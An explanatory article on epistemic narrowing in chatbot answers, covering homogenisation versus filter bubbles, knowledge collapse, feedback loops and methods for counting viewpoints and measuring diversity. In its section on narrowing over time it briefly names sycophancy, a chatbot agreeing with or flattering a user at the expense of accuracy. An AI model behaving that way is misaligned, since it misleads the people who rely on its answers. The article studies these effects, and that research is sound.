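# Epistemic Narrowing in Language Model Outputs: Measuring Lost Viewpoint Diversity and the Feedback Loops Behind It

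## What narrowing is and where it can happen

Epistemic narrowing is a reduction in the range of claims, explanations and arguments that people can get from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It differs from hallucination, in which a model makes things up, because it can happen even when every answer is accurate. Andrew Peterson of the University of Poitiers, whose work The Decoder reported, gives the example of a user who asks what causes inflation and gets the reply "monetary policy". That reply leaves out other causes economists cite, including energy prices, broken supply chains, government deficits and companies with the power to raise prices. The user also doesn't learn that economists disagree about how much each cause matters.

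One such reply does little harm. Any trouble comes from the number of people asking. The newsletter Big Technology (2026) reported in November that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and handled about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. A schoolteacher who favors one theory of inflation reaches one class, and the teacher next door may well favor another, but a few chatbots that all give the same theory reach a large part of the public.

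Some narrowing is welcome. A question about the capital of Australia needs one answer, and Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) point out in *Narrowing the Horizon* that making a model less toxic and more accurate can also shrink the set of likely outputs. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) acknowledge in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* that too much variety makes it harder for people to coordinate and communicate. Narrowing is a concern for questions like the one on inflation, where several answers are defensible and a reader would be better off knowing them.

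### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model therefore has a probability distribution over possible answers about inflation rather than one fixed answer, and each person who asks gets one answer drawn from that distribution.

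A setting called temperature makes the draws more or less predictable. Suppose a model explains inflation by the money supply with probability 0.6, by supply shocks with probability 0.3 and by company pricing with probability 0.1. A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. At *T* = 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and close to zero the model gives the money supply explanation almost every time. At *T* = 2 they become more even, at about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Real systems apply temperature to each token rather than to whole explanations, but the tendency is the same. A high temperature also makes nonsense more likely, which limits its use for recovering an explanation that the model hardly ever produces.

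The probabilities come from training. A base model has only learned to predict text, and according to Anthropic's glossary, it needs skilful prompting to answer questions well. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they show the model example answers, ask people to rate or compare its replies, and reward it for the kind people prefer. If raters like a crisp reply about the money supply, the 0.6 above might become 0.95, and the other two explanations would share the remaining 0.05.

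Retrieval and memory also shape an answer without changing the trained model. Retrieval gives the model documents from a search, so an answer about inflation may follow whichever articles the search engine ranks first. Memory adds a user's stated preferences or past conversations to the text the model reads before it replies. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) recommends this use of memory for services where storing a separate set of parameters for every user is impractical.

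### Five places where the range can shrink

The smallest scale at which narrowing can happen is a single answer. A reply about inflation may name one cause or six, and it may present them as competing explanations or treat one as fact and the others as minor. Broad individual answers don't guarantee breadth across users, because if everyone gets the same six causes, they all miss a seventh.

Narrowing can also occur across repeated answers from one model. A researcher can put the inflation question to the same chatbot a hundred times, in a fresh conversation each time, and see how often the explanation changes. Few users do this, but a hundred users who each ask once unknowingly run the same test together. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, use the term "accessible diversity" for the range of answers that ordinary prompting produces, including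 when many people send the same prompt. They contrast it with the diversity a user can recover more deliberately, such as by asking for several answers at once or pressing for alternatives. One of their examples is the theorem that there are infinitely many prime numbers, which has at least 200 known proofs. A student who has never heard of the other proofs will not ask for them, and so will not see those that appear only on request.

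Different models can also resemble one another. A user who distrusts one chatbot's account of inflation may try a rival company's, but this helps only if the two accounts differ. Peter and colleagues use the term generative monoculture, from Wu and colleagues (2025), for outputs much less diverse than the available training data, and they also apply it to convergence between model families. In the debate on hiring, lending and criminal justice, Kleinberg and Raghavan used an older term, algorithmic monoculture, in 2021 for decisions that all come from one algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a quick analogy with agriculture, where a single blight can ruin a uniform crop, does not prove such uniformity bad. Anyone who objects to sameness among chatbots likewise has to show what somebody loses by it.

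One user's conversations can narrow over weeks or months because memory lets earlier conversations change later answers. Someone who complained about supermarket profits in March may ask about inflation in June and get a reply that opens with company pricing. Recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product, can narrow in a similar way. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who watches several anime clips, is shown more anime, and so gives more feedback on anime, until travel and science fade from the feed. Chatbots add the risk of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so makes the answer less accurate or independent.

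Finally, narrowing can happen in the population, in what people know, believe and write about inflation from one year to the next. This can happen even while the models improve. If readers switch from a dozen newspapers that disagree with each other to one chatbot with a decent spread of answers, the public's range of views may shrink even if the chatbot's spread improves every year. Equally, a narrow chatbot has little effect on a public that reads widely elsewhere.

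### The same narrow set for everyone, or a different one for each

In homogenisation, everybody gets the same small set of views. In a filter bubble each person also gets a small set, but a different one, because the system selects according to what it knows about that person. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, pull the two apart by asking how much the average content differs from user to user, and how varied the content is for any one user. They had recommendation algorithms in mind, but the distinction carries over. Take four users and four explanations of inflation:

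| What the users get | Variety for each user | Difference between users | Explanations in the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four get only the money supply (homogenisation) | Low | Low | One |
| Each gets a different single explanation (filter bubble) | Low | High | Four |
| All four get all four explanations | High | Low | Four |
| Each gets several, in a different mix | High | High | Four |

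If a researcher pools all the answers and counts the explanations, the filter bubble looks the same as the case in which every user hears every explanation. Studying a single user doesn't distinguish the filter bubble from homogenisation, because that user hears one explanation in both cases. The table also shows that similarity between users is not itself the harm. Four people who all know all four explanations are as similar as four people who all know only the same one, but they are much better informed.

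People worried about homogenisation before they worried about filter bubbles. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, recalls that critics in the post-war decades expected it from television, which had only a few channels. The internet activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" and used it as the title of a 2011 book. In an extract published by Outlook Business as *Cause for Concern*, he defines it as prediction engines creating "a unique universe of information for each of us". He thought three things about it were new: you are alone in your bubble, you cannot see it, and you did not choose to enter it. His examples, in an interview with The Marginalian (2011), were Facebook, Google and Yahoo News. A chatbot with memory has at least the first two features, because its answer draws on a history that no one else shares, and the user never sees the answer a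 stranger would have got. However, Pariser did not define the filter bubble in a way that researchers could measure, and Anwar and colleagues describe a continuing dispute over whether filter bubbles exist even on the older platforms.

"Echo chamber" is a looser term. When Peterson discusses social media, he uses it for communities that people select for themselves, and "filter bubble" for cases where a recommendation system selects for them. But he also writes of an echo chamber effect when people keep meeting the same restricted set of information through AI. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes echo chambers in both recommender systems and chatbots. In the broad sense that covers all these uses, an echo chamber is a setting in which a person mostly meets agreement, regardless of who or what arranges it.

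Personalising models to reduce homogenisation can create filter bubbles. Gârbacea argues that training on pooled ratings serves an "average user" who represents no real person well, and wants models to learn individual preferences instead, but lists filter bubbles among the dangers. Qiu and colleagues hold that personalisation only breaks one collective echo chamber into many small ones. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) examines when personalised assistance can preserve diversity across authors. That is a real benefit, but authors can remain different from one another even when each of them encounters very little variety.

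### Diversity, collapse and lock-in

Epistemic diversity is the range of distinct claims, explanations or lines of reasoning that a source makes available. The idea comes from philosophy of science and social epistemology, the study of how groups come to know things. Kirsten and colleagues trace it to writers such as Helen Longino, who argued in 1990 that a varied community can catch blind spots that a lone reasoner misses. Their definition for language models counts only valid answers. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, define it as the diversity of claims about the world in a set of outputs, and that wording does not require the claims to be true. A model that makes up five new causes of inflation therefore becomes more diverse under the second definition but not the first.

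Neither definition is about the representation of social groups. A chatbot could look balanced by citing one economist from each political camp, yet leave out most of what each camp knows.

Model collapse is the loss of rare content, and later of quality, when models train repeatedly on model-written data. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term in 2023, and other researchers have since used it in other senses. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) count eight definitions, some of which conflict. As a result, two people can look at the same graph and disagree about whether a model has collapsed.

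Peterson proposed the term "knowledge collapse" in April 2024, in a paper that the journal *AI and Society* published the following January. He uses it for something that happens to people, the progressive narrowing of both the information available to them and their sense of what is available and worth having. The second part matters because a rare account of inflation may survive in an archive but still fall out of use if everyone thinks it is not worth the trip.

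Some economists use "knowledge collapse" differently. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar start from the observation that people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everybody knows. If AI advice replaces that effort, the additions stop. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises the resulting collapse as the gradual disappearance of society's stock of useful general knowledge. Peterson is concerned with the range of knowledge rather than the stock as a whole, and Wright and colleagues and Peter and colleagues both follow Peterson.

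Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in", a term they take from earlier writing about AI and values, for a state in which one set of beliefs remains dominant while the alternatives dwindle or vanish. Their historical example of a false belief that locked in is geocentrism, the doctrine that the sun goes round the earth. A population can recover from narrowing, but once a belief locks in, contrary evidence no longer dislodges it.

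### From training data to users and back

The suspected causes form a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs change the people or data from which it, or a later model, then learns. Training text contains some views far more often than others, and a model that learns frequent patterns best may favour those views even more. Post-training may then raise the probability of answers that raters like. Some users adopt the claims or framing they read, then write articles, posts and essays, and rate chatbot replies. Developers train the next model on some of this material. Both Sourati and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues describe such a loop.

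Shorter loops need no retraining. In one, a chatbot's answer appears on a web page, a search finds the page, and the model draws on it for its next answer. *RAG Collapse* (2026), named for retrieval-augmented generation, adds that this can happen even when a person wrote every sentence on the page. A journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and writes up the list in their own words still passes on the model's answer, and software that detects AI text would not flag the article. A chatbot's memory of a user creates an even smaller loop, between that user's opinions and the replies they get.

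Each link in the feedback loop needs its own evidence. Researchers can establish that outputs are narrow by testing models alone, but they need experiments with people to find out whether readers change their views or their writing. It is harder to learn whether those changes affect the next model, because developers filter and mix their data and outsiders rarely see the result. Peter and colleagues combine research on models that lose diversity when they train on synthetic text with research on users who grow more alike, and suggest that a feedback loop is emerging. This is a sensible hypothesis, but both findings could be true without a complete loop, for instance if fresh human writing outweighs recycled writing in the next training set. A simulation can show what a complete loop would do under given assumptions, but not whether one exists in practice.

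People can also break the feedback loop deliberately. Peterson treats this as the main difference from model collapse, because a model cannot choose its training data. A person who suspects that the neglected explanations of inflation are worth having can look for them, but only if they know, or at least guess, that those explanations exist.

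## Turning answers into viewpoints that can be counted

Chatbot answers are usually a few paragraphs of prose, so researchers have to decide what counts as one viewpoint before they can measure how diverse the answers are. Suppose three people ask whether the government should cap supermarket prices. One reply supports a cap because supermarkets are profiteering, another supports it because poor families can't wait for inflation to fall, and the third opposes it because caps cause shortages. Counting positions gives two viewpoints, and counting reasons gives three. Counting factual claims might give thirty, many of them facts about food prices that all three replies share.

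The choice of what to count can change a result a great deal. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews by language models with reviews by people. Gemini 2.5 did best when it wrote as a series of personas, and its reviews then touched on 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised. Coverage was considerably lower for every model when the unit was a whole perspective on the book rather than a topic.

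### Survey options

The easiest method is to use an existing survey. A researcher gives the model a statement and a list of options, and a short program finds the option the model picked in its reply. The results can be compared directly with those of people who took the same survey. However, hardly anyone talks to a chatbot this way, and a model's survey answers poorly predict what it writes when people ask in other ways.

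Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* with the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral one. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they found had used prompts meant to make the model pick an option. Without that pressure, all ten models they tested often failed to pick one, and four never picked one. They read 100 of these unusable replies and found that 63 gave arguments for both sides. The survey format therefore discards many of the answers that contain more than one viewpoint.

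Small changes in wording also changed the model's answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". The researchers then had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance on each proposition. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in prose, and Mistral did the same on 23. No proposition showed the reverse pattern. Random instability would produce flips in both directions, so the format must have shifted the answers.

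Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that eight open models' questionnaire profiles differed substantially from the probabilities the same models gave to different replies to everyday queries. They attribute the difference to words in the questionnaire items that reveal which trait is being tested, which lead models to give socially desirable answers. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that the left-of-centre bias models show on abstract questionnaires did not carry over to 48 real Swiss referenda, on which nine leading models sided most with centrist parties. Two of the nine voted no on at least 83% of the referenda, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals, which looks more like caution about change than ideology.

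*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open-weight models in 14 languages and found that prompt wording, language and answer format could all change a model's measured political position. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that switching between closed, scaled and open questions often reversed the ranking of three small models. A trend in survey answers across model releases may therefore reflect a change in how models handle questionnaires rather than in what they tell ordinary users.

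### Stances for and against

Researchers can instead let the model write freely and then label the text as for or against something. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) took requests for help with writing from five collections of real chats and replaced the subject of each with a placeholder. This produced 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", which they combined with 212 political issues. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, then gave each response one of five labels, from "only pro" to "only con", or marked it as a refusal.

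The researchers checked Llama's labels against 500 responses they had labelled by hand. Llama's macro F1, a measure of accuracy that weights every label equally and has a maximum of 1, was 0.77. It rose to 0.88 when they merged the "only" labels with the "mostly" labels, and Llama almost never mistook a text in favour for a text against.

Stance labels can be fairly reliable, but they are coarse. An essay that praises capitalism for economic growth and one that praises it for personal freedom get the same label. The neutral label is coarser still, because it covers both an essay that makes the best case for each side and an essay that avoids the issue. GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its responses on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 69 of those the stance was neutral. The label alone doesn't show whether its neutral essays on those 69 issues argue each side well or avoid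 the issue.

### Atomic claims

An atomic claim is a single statement about the world that makes sense on its own. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, built a procedure for counting such claims on a large scale, which they used to compare 27 models with one another and with web search. It has five steps:

1. They picked 200 of the IssueBench templates, keeping requests for information and dropping creative ones such as songs. They inserted each of 155 topics into every template and sent the prompts to every model. The 200 prompts about Napoleon stand for 200 people who want to know about him and ask in different ways.
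2. Llama 3.1 70B split each answer into claims, three sentences at a time. It had instructions to make each claim complete in itself, so "he was born there in 1769" should become "Napoleon was born in Corsica in 1769". The 1.7 million answers yielded 69.5 million claims.
3. Comparing every claim with every other would have taken far too long. Software turned each claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with related content near each other, and looked up the six most similar earlier claims. In a trial that looked up ten, 98.4% of the matches were among the first six.
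4. A smaller model tested each of the six pairs for entailment in both directions. One claim entails another if the second has to be true whenever the first is. "Napoleon was born in Corsica in 1769" entails "Napoleon was born in Corsica", but not the reverse, so these count as two claims. "Napoleon's birthplace was Corsica" and "Napoleon was born in Corsica" entail each other and count as one.
5. A claim with a match joined the cluster of its best match, and a claim without one started a new cluster. This can produce chains, in which A matches B and B matches C but A and C no longer mean the same. To break up large clusters of that kind, the researchers ran DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points lying close together.

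The entailment test takes the most computation, but embeddings alone can miss the difference between a claim and its denial. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Wright and colleagues give the example "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory". Adding "not" produces a sentence with a similarity of 0.94 to the original. Replacing "information" with "quantum", which makes a different and false claim, lowers the similarity to 0.805. The negated sentence scores so high because embeddings are good at matching sentences about the same subject, as a claim and its denial are. If a model told half its users that Shannon founded the field and the other half that he didn't, a count based on similarity could treat all of them as having heard the same thing.

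The researchers checked their clusters for cohesion and for missed matches. Cohesion, a rating from 1 to 5 of how much information the claims in a cluster share, averaged 4.17. Of the claims that the procedure had left ungrouped, 13.79% belonged in an existing cluster. When the researchers grouped claims by embedding similarity alone, cohesion fell to 3.48, but the share of missed matches also fell, to 0.4%. A strict test overstates the model's diversity because it leaves some duplicates apart, while a loose test understates it because it merges different claims.

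A cohesion rating of 4 means that most of the sentences in a cluster share at least one piece of information, so an average of 4.17 also doesn't show that they all mean the same thing. An AI judge produced both averages from 15,000 samples, and its cohesion ratings correlated with human ones at 0.68. The larger worry for comparisons between models is that errors may be uneven. If the entailment test misses more matches when the wording varies, a model that phrases one fact in ten ways will score as more diverse than a model that repeats it word for word.

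Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, split Reddit comments into atomic claims and check how many of them a model's answer covers. In the published peer reviews, the area chair asked for evidence on how often their entailment matching is wrong, and for a study of whether higher scores agree with people's own sense of pluralism. The researchers had told reviewers that further checks, including a human evaluation of the matching, did not change their findings.

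Even a perfect count of claims would not capture how they fit together. The claim "food prices rose by a fifth" can appear in an argument for price caps or in one against them. A model's count could also rise because its answers include trivia, such as the middle names of finance ministers in an answer about inflation.

### Arguments and their reasons

An argument includes a conclusion and the reasons for it, which is closer to what most people mean by a viewpoint. On some websites, such as the debating site Kialo, users already post each argument for or against a proposition separately. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) uses 762 Kialo arguments on 100 topics. For the proposition that everyone in the US should have a right to basic healthcare, one argument in favour is that it would save many lives, and one against is that it could cause a shortage of doctors.

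Ordinary essays need an extra step to extract their arguments. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a study of newspaper debates, used Gemini 3 Flash to extract one main argument and a list of supporting ones from each essay. The model then labeled each pair of arguments from the same debate as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different.

The method is weakest at deciding whether two statements make the same argument. "Supermarkets are profiteering" and "supermarkets have too much market power" could be one argument or two, and a researcher who counts such pairs as one will find less diversity. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.61 with all four labels and 0.80 when they only had to decide whether the overlap was substantial. Results that depend only on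 whether the overlap is substantial are therefore more reliable than results that depend on the finer distinctions.

Some differences don't show up in conclusions. In the prime-number example from Kirsten and colleagues, all the proofs end in the same statement, so someone counting conclusions would find only one viewpoint.

### Breadth within an answer and variety across answers

Whatever the unit, a researcher can look for it within one answer or across many. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines a kind of pluralism for each case. A model has Overton pluralism if its answer contains every reasonable position on the question. The paper defines a position as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas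 that the public finds acceptable. A model has distributional pluralism if, over many answers, it gives each position as often as a chosen population does.

A badly drawn window leads to false balance, in which a model presents a fringe view as the equal of a well-supported one. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs two fractions:

- Coverage is the number of reference viewpoints that the answer includes, divided by the number of viewpoints in the reference set.
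- Validity is that same number divided by all the viewpoints in the answer.

If a reference set contains four viewpoints and an answer includes three of them plus two that nobody holds, coverage is 3/4 and validity is 3/5. A model that listed every possible view would have full coverage but very low validity. Both fractions depend on the reference set, and therefore on who proposed the viewpoints and who judged them defensible.

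In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) let members of the public define the reference set. They recruited 1,208 people in the US and gave each three questions from a pool of 60. For each question, participants wrote down their own view, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. Software then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. Defining viewpoints by groups of people rather than by text avoids having to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average.

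A question on gun control produced six viewpoints. An answer that covers only two of them, stricter laws (favoured by about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (held by about 5%), has a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, which gives the same answer about 0.66. Which version to use depends on how much rare views should count.

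The eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on the unweighted score. Pooling all eight, and counting a view as covered if any one model covered it, would raise the score to only 0.69. But a low score doesn't prove that an answer left a view out, because people who share a view can disagree about whether an answer represents it. On the weighted score, seven of the eight models did worse than an imaginary model that satisfied only the largest group on every question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that noisier ratings within large groups may be part of the reason.

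Each answer can cover many viewpoints even when all the answers are the same. Suppose 100 people ask what causes inflation, and there are four defensible positions. One model gives all 100 people the same balanced survey of the four. Another gives each person only one position, with each position going to 25 people.

| | Coverage of each answer | Different answers among 100 users | Share of each position in the pool |
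|---|---|---|---|
| Same survey for everyone | 4/4 | 1 | 25% |
| One position per person | 1/4 | 4 | 25% |

The survey has perfect coverage and the single positions have poor coverage, but the single positions vary more across answers. Pooling hides this difference, just as it hides a filter bubble, and the claim procedure of Wright and colleagues pools claims in this way. The survey is clearly better for someone who asks once, but a researcher who measured only the similarity of answers would report the survey as a complete collapse.

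Real models show a milder form of this pattern. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, put 434 yes-or-no questions on controversial subjects to Llama 2 five times each, before and after post-training. GPT-4 labelled each reply as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly picked a side, but the side could change between replies. The post-trained model gave many more "both" replies, and its five replies to each question were more consistent. By these labels, post-training made individual answers broader but reduced the variety across them. Two replies labelled "both" could still give different arguments for each side, which the labels do not record.

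### When a language model does the labelling

Researchers increasingly use language models to split answers, compare arguments and sort stances, because people are too slow and expensive. Models can also be expensive. Wright and colleagues ran about 744 million entailment tests and used a smaller, less accurate model because they estimated that GPT-5 would have cost about $44,640.

An AI judge may itself recognize only a narrow range of viewpoints. If it has mostly learned the common arguments about inflation, it may group an unusual one with the nearest familiar argument. If people produce more unusual arguments than models do, these errors would lower the count for people more, making the gap between people and models look smaller than it is. Judges can also count too many viewpoints. When Nie and colleagues asked models to count the distinct opinions in a paragraph, the models overestimated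 the number. They also misread concessions, where a writer grants a point to the other side before rejecting its conclusion.

Such mistakes can change a study's conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested 18 models on 37 labelling tasks from social science, producing 13 million labels, and checked how often a researcher would draw a wrong conclusion from them. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65%, in some configurations, for classifying ideology and framing, the tasks closest to labelling viewpoints. Neither careful prompting nor high labelling accuracy eliminated the risk. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed, at least one tested combination of model and prompt could make one appear. A researcher who tries several judges and keeps the one with the clearest result can therefore unintentionally find narrowing that isn't there.

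Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested a judge more directly, by having Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how well each participant would feel represented. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but they calculated it by substituting Gemini's predictions for one model at a time and keeping the human ratings for the other seven. Their published table lists the human and predicted scores for all eight models, and the rank correlation between those two columns is only about 0.26. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked seventh by human ratings and first by Gemini's. The scores are close together, so small errors can reorder them, but a developer who used this judge to choose the most pluralistic model would have chosen one of the least pluralistic by human ratings. Poole-Dayan and colleagues present the judge as a supplement to human studies and warn that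 it may inherit biases from the underlying model.

The judge can also change between measurements. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) used the same benchmark with a modified judge prompt, which its authors thought was fairer to answers that present many perspectives. They describe the result as an adjusted setting, not a replacement for the original score, so the two sets of scores shouldn't be plotted together. The same applies if a developer updates the judge between one year's measurement and the next, because the score could change even if the answers didn't.

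Researchers tracking viewpoint diversity over several years can guard against this by storing the original answers and relabelling all of them whenever the judge changes. Having people label a sample each year would show whether the judge labels answers from new models as accurately as those from old ones. Downloadable models also help, because nobody can alter or withdraw a saved copy. Wright and colleagues used such models for both splitting and matching, so the same versions could process answers from future models.

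## Diversity formulas and what each one misses

After sorting a chatbot's answers into viewpoints, researchers can calculate each viewpoint's share. Suppose a chatbot answers the inflation question 100 times and gives the money supply as the cause in 70 answers, supply shocks in 15, company pricing in 10 and government deficits in 5. A diversity formula reduces those shares to a single number, which researchers can plot from year to year. That number always leaves out some information about the shares, and one formula's result can rise while another's falls on the same answers.

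Stirling (2007) divided diversity into three properties. Variety is the number of viewpoints, balance is how evenly the answers divide among them, and disparity is how much the viewpoints differ from one another. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and Melnik, 2025) reviewed more than 300 papers on language technology and found that the most common measures count categories or average the distances between texts, while measures of balance alone are rare. But balance is what declines when a chatbot goes from giving four explanations equally often to giving one of them 70% of the time.

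### Counts, entropy and effective numbers

Richness is the number of viewpoints that appear at least once, so the inflation chatbot scores 4. It would still score 4 if it blamed the money supply in 97 answers and gave each of the other three explanations once. Richness also depends heavily on how many answers a researcher collects. A sample of ten answers would miss the government deficits explanation about 60% of the time.

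Shannon entropy takes the shares into account:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of viewpoint i, and Σ sums over all viewpoints. Entropy is 0 if every answer gives the same viewpoint. With four viewpoints, it peaks at 1.39, when all four are equally common. The inflation chatbot scores 0.91. As van Dam points out in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019), entropy measures uncertainty, and its units are bits or nats rather than viewpoints. That makes changes in it hard to interpret. If a model goes from 1,000 equally common claims to 500, its entropy falls by only a tenth, from 9.97 bits to 8.97.

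Hill numbers, which come from ecology, turn the shares into an effective number of viewpoints. This is the number of equally common viewpoints that would give the same diversity score. Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014), in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, give the formula as

D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The order q controls how much rare viewpoints add to the result. At q = 1 the exponent is undefined, because it divides by 1 − q, but as q approaches 1 the result approaches e raised to the power of the entropy.

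| Order | Calculation for 70/15/10/5 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0 (richness) | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 4 |
| q = 1 (Hill-Shannon) | e^0.914 | 2.50 |
| q = 2 (Hill-Simpson) | 1 / (0.49 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0025) | 1.90 |

The sum in the last row, 0.525, is the probability that two answers drawn at random agree.

*Estimating Mean Rarity*, a guide to the MeanRarity software for ecologists, treats Hill numbers as averages of rarity, where a viewpoint's rarity is 1 divided by its share. The four explanations have rarities of 1.43, 6.67, 10 and 20. Weighting these by share gives the same three results: an ordinary average of 4, a geometric mean of 2.50 and a harmonic mean of 1.90. They differ because a large rarity raises an ordinary average much more than it raises a harmonic mean.

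Wright and colleagues write the formula in this rarity form and index it by l, where l = 1 − q, so their l = 0 is order 1 and their l = 1 is richness. Raising l gives rare claims more influence, the opposite of raising q. A reader who misses this could compare one paper's raw count of claims (q = 0) with another paper's effective number (l = 0) and think both were "order zero".

Hill numbers, unlike entropy, change in proportion to the range of claims. Suppose a second chatbot has the same 70/15/10/5 split, but over four different explanations. Pooling equal numbers of answers from the two chatbots doubles every Hill number, to 8, 4.99 and 3.81, while entropy rises only from 0.91 to 1.61. If a Hill number halves between two model releases, the range of claims has halved in an ordinary sense.

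Chao and colleagues recommend reporting at least orders 0, 1 and 2, because they are sensitive to different changes. If the chatbot's shares shift to 85/5/5/5, richness stays at 4 while order 1 drops from 2.50 to 1.80 and order 2 from 1.90 to 1.37. If the chatbot instead stops mentioning government deficits and blames the money supply in those five answers, richness drops to 3, but orders 1 and 2 fall less than in the first case, to 2.08 and 1.68.

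An effective number can still mislead about how evenly responses are spread. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time. Among the 617 responses that offered a single metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river, and no other comparison reached 6%. Yet the effective number at order 1 was 1.86, which could be read as two about equally common metaphors. Reporting the largest share next to the effective number prevents this misreading, but neither figure shows which viewpoint is most common. If the chatbot switched to blaming government deficits in 70 answers and the money supply in 5, every score so far would stay the same.

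### Why equal numbers of prompts are not a fair comparison

A sample can miss some of what a model could produce, and it usually misses more when the model is more diverse. Suppose model A draws on 10 equally likely claims and model B on 1,000, and a researcher collects 100 claims from each. The sample from A will almost certainly contain all 10, while the sample from B will contain about 95 different claims and miss more than 900. Equal sample sizes therefore understate the difference between the models, making B look nine or ten times as diverse as A when it is really 100 times as diverse.

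Sample coverage measures how complete a sample is. It is the probability that the next claim from the model would match one already in the sample. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found that the claims seen only once are enough to estimate it, because a sample full of one-offs is a sign that many more claims are still to come. Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, developed a more accurate version:

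C = 1 − (f₁/n) × [(n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)]

Here n is the number of claims in the sample, f₁ is the number of different claims seen exactly once, and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If a sample of 100 claims includes 20 seen once and 10 seen twice, f₁/n is 0.2 and the part in square brackets is 1,980/2,000, or 0.99. Coverage is therefore 1 − 0.198, or about 0.80, which means roughly one in five further claims would be new.

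Chao and Jost's appendix includes real beetle counts from two forest sites. The regrown forest yielded 140 species and the old-growth forest 112. But the formula gives a coverage of 0.93 for the regrown forest and 0.65 for the old-growth forest, where 84 of the species appeared only once. The old-growth forest's lower species count may only reflect less complete sampling.

Rarefaction corrects for this by randomly discarding data from the more complete sample until both have the same coverage. In the example of the two models, A reaches 10% coverage with a single claim, while B needs about 105 claims, of which about 100 are different. This gives the correct ratio of 100 to 1. Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021) recommend comparing samples at equal coverage rather than equal effort. The correction matters for language models. When Wright and colleagues collected 200 responses per model on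 each topic, coverage ranged from about 20% to 80%, so they cut the samples down to the lowest coverage that any model reached on that topic.

Comparing models at such a low common coverage means discarding much of the data from the better-sampled ones. Even at 99% coverage, the remaining 1% of a model's output can contain a very large number of rare claims. Mistakes in matching claims also affect the estimate. If software fails to match two sentences that make the same claim, it may count them as two one-off claims, which makes the sample look less complete than it is.

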